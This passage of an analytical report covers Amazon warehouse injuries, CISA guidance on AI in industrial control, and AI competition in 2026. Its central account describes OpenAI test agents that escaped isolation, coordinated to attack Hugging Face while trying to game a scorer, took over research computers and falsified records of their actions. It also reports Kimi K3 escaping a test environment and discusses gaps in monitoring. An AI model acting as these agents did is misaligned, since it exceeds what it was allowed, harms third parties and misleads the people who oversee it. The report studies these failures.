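| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

Almost all of the improvement came in 2020, and the rate in 2023 was about the same as in 2020. Starting from 2019 also makes Amazon's improvement look larger, because its rate that year was 24% higher than in 2017. Measured from 2017, the decline is about 10%. Comparing Amazon with the second column understates the gap between it and other companies, because about two thirds of those large warehouses belonged to Amazon. The Senate HELP Committee calculated that Amazon's rate was nearly double the rate at all other companies' warehouses in each of seven years.

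Amazon's argument about the trend is also weak because many things besides speed changed over those years, including equipment and training. The large fall in 2020 could even support the committee's case, since Amazon paused discipline for slow work that year, but the pandemic also changed much else in the warehouses.

The Senate investigation's evidence also has limits. Workers who contact a Senate inquiry are more likely than others to have a complaint, and Sanders was already a prominent critic of Amazon. The company supplied 285 documents but refused to provide the internal emails the committee requested, so the committee saw only part of the decision-making.

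### When the quota is the cut corner

A robot can be safer than the work it replaces while the pace of work around it causes new injuries. An engineer testing the robot can confirm that it stops when someone steps in front of it, but not that a person can safely take 3,000 items from it in a shift. A manager can also raise the quota without changing the robot, and nobody would have to repeat its safety tests.

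Amazon most clearly met the test for corner-cutting when it ended its pause on discipline after its own team had found that the pause reduced injuries. The Elderwand limit is a weaker case because Amazon never adopted it and no law required it.

The evidence on motive is better than in most suspected cases. Amazon's documents cite productivity and on-time delivery, and fast delivery is central to how it competes. In 2023 it delivered seven billion items on the same or next day. However, the documents the committee quotes do not name a rival, and a company without competitors might also want more work from each employee. Amazon's two teams disagreed about whether a slower pace would have prevented injuries, but the results from Burtch and colleagues support the team that found a link.

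Penalties have given Amazon little reason to slow down. OSHA can fine an employer just over $16,000 for a serious violation, and its proposed penalties for more than 50 violations at Amazon over two years came to less than $300,000. Amazon's profit in 2023 was $36.9 billion, which works out to $300,000 in under five minutes. By late 2024, four states had passed laws requiring warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas. The Senate investigators want a federal version that would also ban quotas that prevent people from following safety rules. Unlike robot standards, such a law would regulate the pace of work directly.

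Amazon promised in 2021 to halve its injury rate by 2025. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, found in *Failure to Deliver* (2025) that the 2024 rate was still more than 80% above that goal, and that 38% of Amazon's American warehouse workers were at sites where the rate had risen since 2023. The coalition wants to organise these workers, but its figures come from the data Amazon gives OSHA. In an earlier analysis, it found that injuries rose by as much as 59% during busy periods in 2023, though extra staff and hours could account for some of that increase.

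The dispute was still active in late 2026. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) describes renewed scrutiny of whether the machines "dictate the pace of work". Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* reports that union members won a state investigation into a New York warehouse after injuries there. Across all industries, private employers in the United States reported fewer injuries and illnesses in 2025 than in any year since 2003, according to Claims Journal's *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries, Illnesses Fell to Lowest Level Since 2003* (2026). However, a national total cannot separate the effect of robots from changes in the kinds of jobs people do.

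### AI in industrial control systems

AI is also entering operational technology, the computers and devices that control physical equipment such as pumps, generators and traffic signals. On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from the United States and six allied countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, helped lead the work. The guidance is voluntary and is meant for owners of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies.

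Most of the AI that CISA describes close to the machinery is fairly simple predictive models that detect signs of equipment failure in advance or help a controller keep a process within safe limits. Companies typically use language models further from the machinery, in business systems that analyse data copied from the plant.

CISA's guidance describes several kinds of failure. A model can become less accurate when a plant changes its production process, because the new conditions no longer match the training data. Attackers can manipulate the data or use prompt injection. A language model can also give an operator a plausible but false answer, so CISA advises that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Linking systems more closely can let one mistake cause others.

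Too many alarms can overload control room operators. Suppose a plant has 1,000 pumps and two are about to fail. A model that detects both but wrongly flags 2% of the healthy ones will raise about 22 alarms, only two of them real. An operator who has checked many false alarms may dismiss a real one. If a model is usually right, staff may instead stop checking it and lose the skill to run the plant by hand.

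CISA recommends sending data out of the control network for analysis without giving the AI system permanent access back into it. People should approve important actions, and the plant should be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control if the AI fails. This fallback works only if the company keeps training people to operate without AI, and the training budget is easy to cut when the system has run well for years.

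Competition between equipment suppliers could spread AI faster than plant owners can assess it. Some control devices already have built-in AI, which may need an internet connection. A company could therefore acquire an AI system by replacing an old controller. CISA advises buyers to require suppliers to disclose such features and let the operator turn them off. It also notes that most international technical standards for AI focus on office and business computing, so they are a poor guide to whether a model is safe in a chemical plant.

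The guidance cites no recorded accident that AI caused in a control system, so its warnings rest on engineering judgement. Such accidents could go unrecorded, because CISA asks companies to share AI security incidents but does not require it, and many models' reasoning is so hard to trace that investigators might miss a model's part in an accident. Researchers could study how the pace of work at Amazon affected injuries because American employers must record injuries and many must send the figures to OSHA.

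## The frontier race for comparison

A company or country that invests in cheap, widely used AI may spend less on building the strongest systems. That could reduce some dangers, because a very capable model can cause harm inside its developer's laboratory before any customer uses it. The best-documented example is a break-in that OpenAI's test agents carried out in July 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

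On 8 July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, the collection of exploit tasks that Zhipu also used to measure GLM-5.3. OpenAI meant each agent to work without access to the internet or to the other agents, but many found a way around both restrictions.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

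According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then turned to OpenAI's own network and had gained control of a group of research computers by 19 July.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, and within hours they had found a shortcut to the correct answers. They concluded from the published paper about ExploitGym that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got each answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their results.

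Agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical. Some refused to take part, but of the 533 agents using the message board as the attack grew, over 90% soon joined it. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because it had no permission to attack Hugging Face, then continued when another agent posted a go-ahead. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts they studied, all in small and obvious tests.

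The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of this material. Agents running on the same model had joined the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the company's safeguards and how training had produced the behaviour, so OpenAI's own account is the main source on both.

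### Was this corner-cutting?

OpenAI already used automated monitors to read agents' reasoning in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but it did not run them on these tests. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

A team at OpenAI had already seen an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how important that observation was. They repaired the affected service and resumed testing. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own security alert.

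OpenAI left out a safety step that it takes elsewhere, and that step would probably have prevented much of the harm. The evidence that competition caused the omission is weak. OpenAI blames its training methods, gaps in monitoring and poor communication between teams, and does not mention rivals. It restarted the tests within days, which suggests haste, but managers who thought they had fixed an ordinary security fault might have done the same without competitors.

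OpenAI responded by locking away the research model's weights and pausing one stage of training for its latest models. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold at the end of August. A leading developer can therefore pause training for safety while its rivals continue, though OpenAI did so only after a public failure.

### Which conditions were special to frontier work

Some causes of the break-in required a leading laboratory, but most did not.

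| Condition in July 2026 | Could other developers reproduce it? |
|---|---|
| A highly persistent, unreleased model | Not at the time, but OpenAI expected open models to reach similar ability soon |
| Tens of thousands of agents at once, some running for days | Yes, with enough money |
| Training in which agents learn to work together | Yes |
| Impossible tasks with automatic scoring | Yes |
| Tests with fewer safeguards than the public product | Yes |
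| Unknown flaws in the software isolating the agents | Yes |
| No monitoring of the agents' reasoning | Yes |

Matching the number of agents is becoming affordable, although it sounds like the hardest condition to meet. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a simulated attack using 100 million tokens at about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. At the lower price, 1,200 agents using 10 million tokens each would cost about $5,500, and 20,000 agents would cost about $92,000. The computers the agents act on would cost extra. Many medium-sized companies and some criminal groups could pay for such a run.

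Safeguards around the model would also be harder to guarantee. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. Two companies that put different software around identical open weights could therefore face very different risks.

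### AI that speeds up AI research

Leading laboratories also use their strongest models to develop the next ones. If this speeds up progress, everyone has less time to test each model and adapt to it. METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

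The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other laboratories. Most of the tasks had clear right answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. A doubling would still matter a great deal for safety testing, because during a six-week outside evaluation the company would make as much progress as it used to make in twelve weeks.

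Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Competition limited what the public could learn about how fast AI research was accelerating at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That reason may be sincere, since publishing a faster research method would help rivals race. Withholding the evidence also protects Anthropic's lead and makes the estimate harder to check.

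Developers of cheap open models can also use AI in their research, but whoever has the best model and the most computing power should gain the most. METR studied only one company, so its estimate does not measure how much the rest of the industry has accelerated.

### How far open models trail

The lag between closed and open models determines how soon others could reproduce a danger first seen in a frontier model. Researchers usually calculate it by finding the earliest closed model that scored as well as a given open one and measuring the time between their releases.

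| Measure | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, best American open model, same day | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, general ability since January 2026 | Best open models | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
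| Barry, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Part of the variation comes from when researchers start and stop counting. Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December, the lag had grown to 93 days only because 29 more days had passed without a better open model. A model's lag is therefore smallest on the day it is released.

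The lag is longer on hacking tests than on general ones, and longer on long tasks than on short ones. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a long attack on a simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. UK AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because the institute had fewer long tests and could not tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck on a hacking problem or failed to keep to a plan. Barry measured GLM-5.3 in October, after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had sharply raised the closed models' scores.

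The measured gap also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of roughly four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can deliberately prepare a model for a public test, or its questions can end up in the training data by accident. Once the best models get nearly everything right on a test, weaker models can also catch up in score without catching up in ability. To avoid this problem in its history of open models, SemiAnalysis judges an early period by the benchmarks that defined the state of the art at the time.

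The same lag in months can also mean different gaps in ability. Epoch AI puts the average gap at 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If closed models start improving twice as fast, a four-month lag will represent twice as large a gap.

It is uncertain whether the lag is shrinking. On hacking, UK AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so that gap has narrowed. On general ability, Raschka's figures show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days behind in July 2026.

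All these figures compare open models only with publicly available closed models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Outsiders could not test the model behind the Hugging Face break-in, for example. The lag behind true frontier capability must therefore be longer than the published figures, by an unknown amount.

UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to repair software before similar abilities become available without safeguards. In early November that lag was only about two months. Anyone could then download a model with the general ability that public closed models had reached on 1 September, about seven weeks after the break-in. Moonshot had deliberately weakened that model's hacking skills, but another developer may not do the same.

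### Distillation

Open developers may be able to stay close behind partly through distillation, in which they send many questions to a strong model and train a new model to produce similar answers. If the answers include worked solutions to difficult problems, the new model can learn from those steps as well. Collecting these solutions costs far less than discovering good ones through trial and error or paying experts to write them.

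American companies have accused Chinese laboratories of distilling their models on a large scale without permission. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes how the pressure grew in autumn 2026, when the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI acted on the issue, Anthropic complained again, and OpenAI published its first report on measures against distillation. Moonshot denied that Kimi K3 was a copy of existing models and attributed its improvement to original architectural changes.

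佘 sides with Moonshot and cites Kimi K3.1 Pro as evidence against the accusation. The model improved greatly after American companies had strengthened their defences, and it ranked fourth worldwide on one general index. This is some evidence that Moonshot can make progress without fresh access to American models, but it could have collected outputs before the defences went up, or found a way past them. The list of architectural changes does not disprove the accusation either, because a company can design a more efficient model and then train it partly on a rival's answers.

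In 佘's account of the accusation, distillation helps a company catch up but cannot put it in the lead. A fourth-place ranking is consistent with that. Better evidence would be a record of the training data, or an open model that clearly beat every closed one on a difficult new task. Both sides also have commercial reasons for their positions, since Anthropic and OpenAI want to protect an expensive product and Moonshot wants customers to see it as an original developer.

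How much Chinese developers depend on distillation affects safety in two ways. If they depend on it heavily, a slowdown at the American laboratories would slow them too, a few months later. If they depend on it very little, they could keep going and take the lead. Distillation also does not reliably copy safeguards, because a developer can collect thousands of a model's useful answers and leave out its refusals.

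### Kimi K3 leaves its test environment

Kimi K3's reported escape from a test environment in August 2026 resembles the first stage of the OpenAI incident, since the model was also looking for answers. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, two to three months earlier. That gap is about the same as Kimi K3's lag in general ability.

One reported escape is too little to establish a pattern, and it was much less serious than an attack by 700 agents. The environment may also have been partly responsible, since even a weaker system could easily leave a badly sealed one. But the causes OpenAI identified are common in AI training. It found that its agents kept looking for shortcuts when they could not complete a task, and that a training run that contributed to the research model had rewarded some of that behaviour. Any developer that automatically rewards a model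 for finishing tasks can expect the same problem as its models become more capable.

Developers who come later can read OpenAI's report, monitor their agents' reasoning from the start and remove impossible tasks from their tests. But they may have fewer security staff, and OpenAI says its changes took substantial engineering work. OpenAI was able to lock up its research model as soon as it understood what had happened, whereas Moonshot had already published Kimi K3's weights by the time the escape attracted attention.

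A company that competes on breadth is therefore not the first to face a control problem, but it may still face it within months. It must then solve the problem for every organisation that runs the model, or leave each of them to solve it alone.

### Does competition on breadth slow the frontier?

A shift towards breadth would reduce these dangers if it made the leading laboratories slow down, and there is an economic argument that it could. Suppose a new model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $250 million a month more than it would if an equally good open model existed. If an open model takes 12 months to catch up, the developer earns an extra $3 billion. If it takes four months, the developer earns an extra $1 billion, which only just covers the development cost. Investors might then put less money into the next model.

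But the same developer could respond by releasing stronger models more often, so that it always has a model to sell that nobody can download. Interconnects AI describes a similar market, in which open models make a task much cheaper once they can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

Events in 2026 fit the second response better. In July, according to 佘, Kimi K3 cut the lag of open models from more than a year to about four months. In September and October, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released new flagship models, even as they called for slower development. In the same period, by 佘's account, Chinese companies released only smaller, cheaper models until Kimi K3.1 Pro, although Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came out in August. The Chinese companies' emphasis on cheap models did not visibly slow the American companies. But two months is a short time, and the American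 companies must have started work on their models before Kimi K3 appeared.

Wide use can also pay for frontier research. Google and OpenAI earn money from ordinary users and spend some of it on stronger models, so competing successfully on breadth may speed up frontier development. Even a company that gives away its model weights can attract investors and engineers who help it build a more capable model.

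A government has more control than a company over the balance between broad deployment and peak capability, because it can direct subsidies and scarce chips towards adoption. China's AI Plus programme does this to some extent. Directing resources this way would reduce frontier risk only if the chips would otherwise have gone to training the strongest models, and if American laboratories did not speed up to take advantage. OpenAI slowed down in 2026 because of a serious incident, but there is no good evidence that competition from cheap models has slowed any leading laboratory.

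### Who gains power when models are cheap?

A few companies or governments could gain enormous power if they had systems far better than everyone else's at hacking, weapons research or economic planning. Wide access to nearly equal models would make this harder. For example, a state under attack could use an open model to defend itself.

How much protection this gives depends on how long a lead has to last to be decisive. A three-month lead may be enough to find and exploit flaws in an enemy's computers, but it is probably too short to take over an economy. Faster AI research could lengthen the lead. If an open developer starts three months behind and keeps its old pace while the leader doubles its own, after a year the open developer will be seven and a half months behind, and the gap in ability will be five times as large. Published estimates of the lag have not grown like this so far,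 which suggests that open developers have sped up too or still benefit from the leaders' work.

The opposing argument is that cheap AI only shifts dependence to the companies that supply the computers, because running free weights still requires expensive hardware. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after announcing Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other companies supply the computers, but it also gives those companies influence, and many users of open models will rent from a large cloud company just as they would for a closed one.

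Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has raised a different objection to open models, warning that a world dominated by them could lead to "full AI communism". OpenAI would lose sales in such a world. It is reasonable to ask who will pay for expensive research if anyone can have the result for free, but the number of companies that released open models in 2026 suggests that many still find releasing them worthwhile.

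Customers can also depend more on the maker of a connected machine than on the developer of an open-weight model. A hospital can keep using its copy of DeepSeek even if the company closes, but the owner of a connected car or humanoid robot relies on the maker for software, spare parts and often a server. If one country supplied most of the world's cheap robots, its government could pressure foreign owners by stopping updates or ordering the maker to send a harmful one. Buyers can reduce this danger by requiring machines that work offline and using more than one supplier.

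### Losing control through ordinary adoption

Most fears about frontier AI involve a sudden event, such as a system that escapes or a group that seizes power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could also lose control slowly, through many decisions to adopt AI that each seem sensible. If they are right, competition on breadth would increase this catastrophic risk.

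Their argument starts from the idea that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers with wages, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture spreads only if people take part in it. When AI can do a job better or more cheaply, an organisation that keeps employing a person for it falls behind its competitors. As more organisations replace people, those organisations have less reason to respond to what people want.

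Changes in one area then weaken people's influence in others. If workers lose income and bargaining power, they have less influence over politics, and a government that gets most of its revenue from highly automated companies depends less on its citizens' consent. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that rely on oil revenue, whose rulers can often neglect the public. This can happen without any AI system being hostile or seeking power. Eventually people might be unable to reverse the process, because the institutions they would use no longer depend on them.

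Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, has objected that this outcome is unlikely if developers learn to make AI systems that reliably do what their users want at little extra cost. People could ask such systems to warn them that they were losing influence and to act on their behalf. Greenblatt worries more that a small group would use obedient AI to take power deliberately. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that a loyal assistant does not give its owner bargaining power. A company's AI will serve the company, and a worker whose labour nobody needs may understand the problem and still be unable to change it.

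Narayanan and Kapoor start from a different premise in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect adoption to take decades and a growing share of human work to consist of directing and supervising AI. People would then remain necessary, but only if they actually supervised it. If doctors just sign whatever DeepSeek recommends, the hospital may later question whether it needs their signatures.

Events so far mostly show that people can still stop using an AI system after adopting it. Chinese banks and agencies told staff not to install OpenClaw, local officials dropped DeepSeek for a rival model, and China suspended its robotaxis for several months. But in these early cases, the old way of working was still available. Wuhan could do without Apollo Go because it had other taxis and drivers, but it might not have either after 20 years of driverless transport.

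The theory is hard to test because it predicts a long period in which each step looks like ordinary progress. Researchers could still look for early signs, such as wages that stop rising along with output in industries that adopt AI quickly, or important services that can't run for a week without AI. CISA advises plants to keep staff who can operate them by hand. This advice was meant to limit accidents, but it would also preserve some of the control that Kulveit and colleagues fear people will give up.
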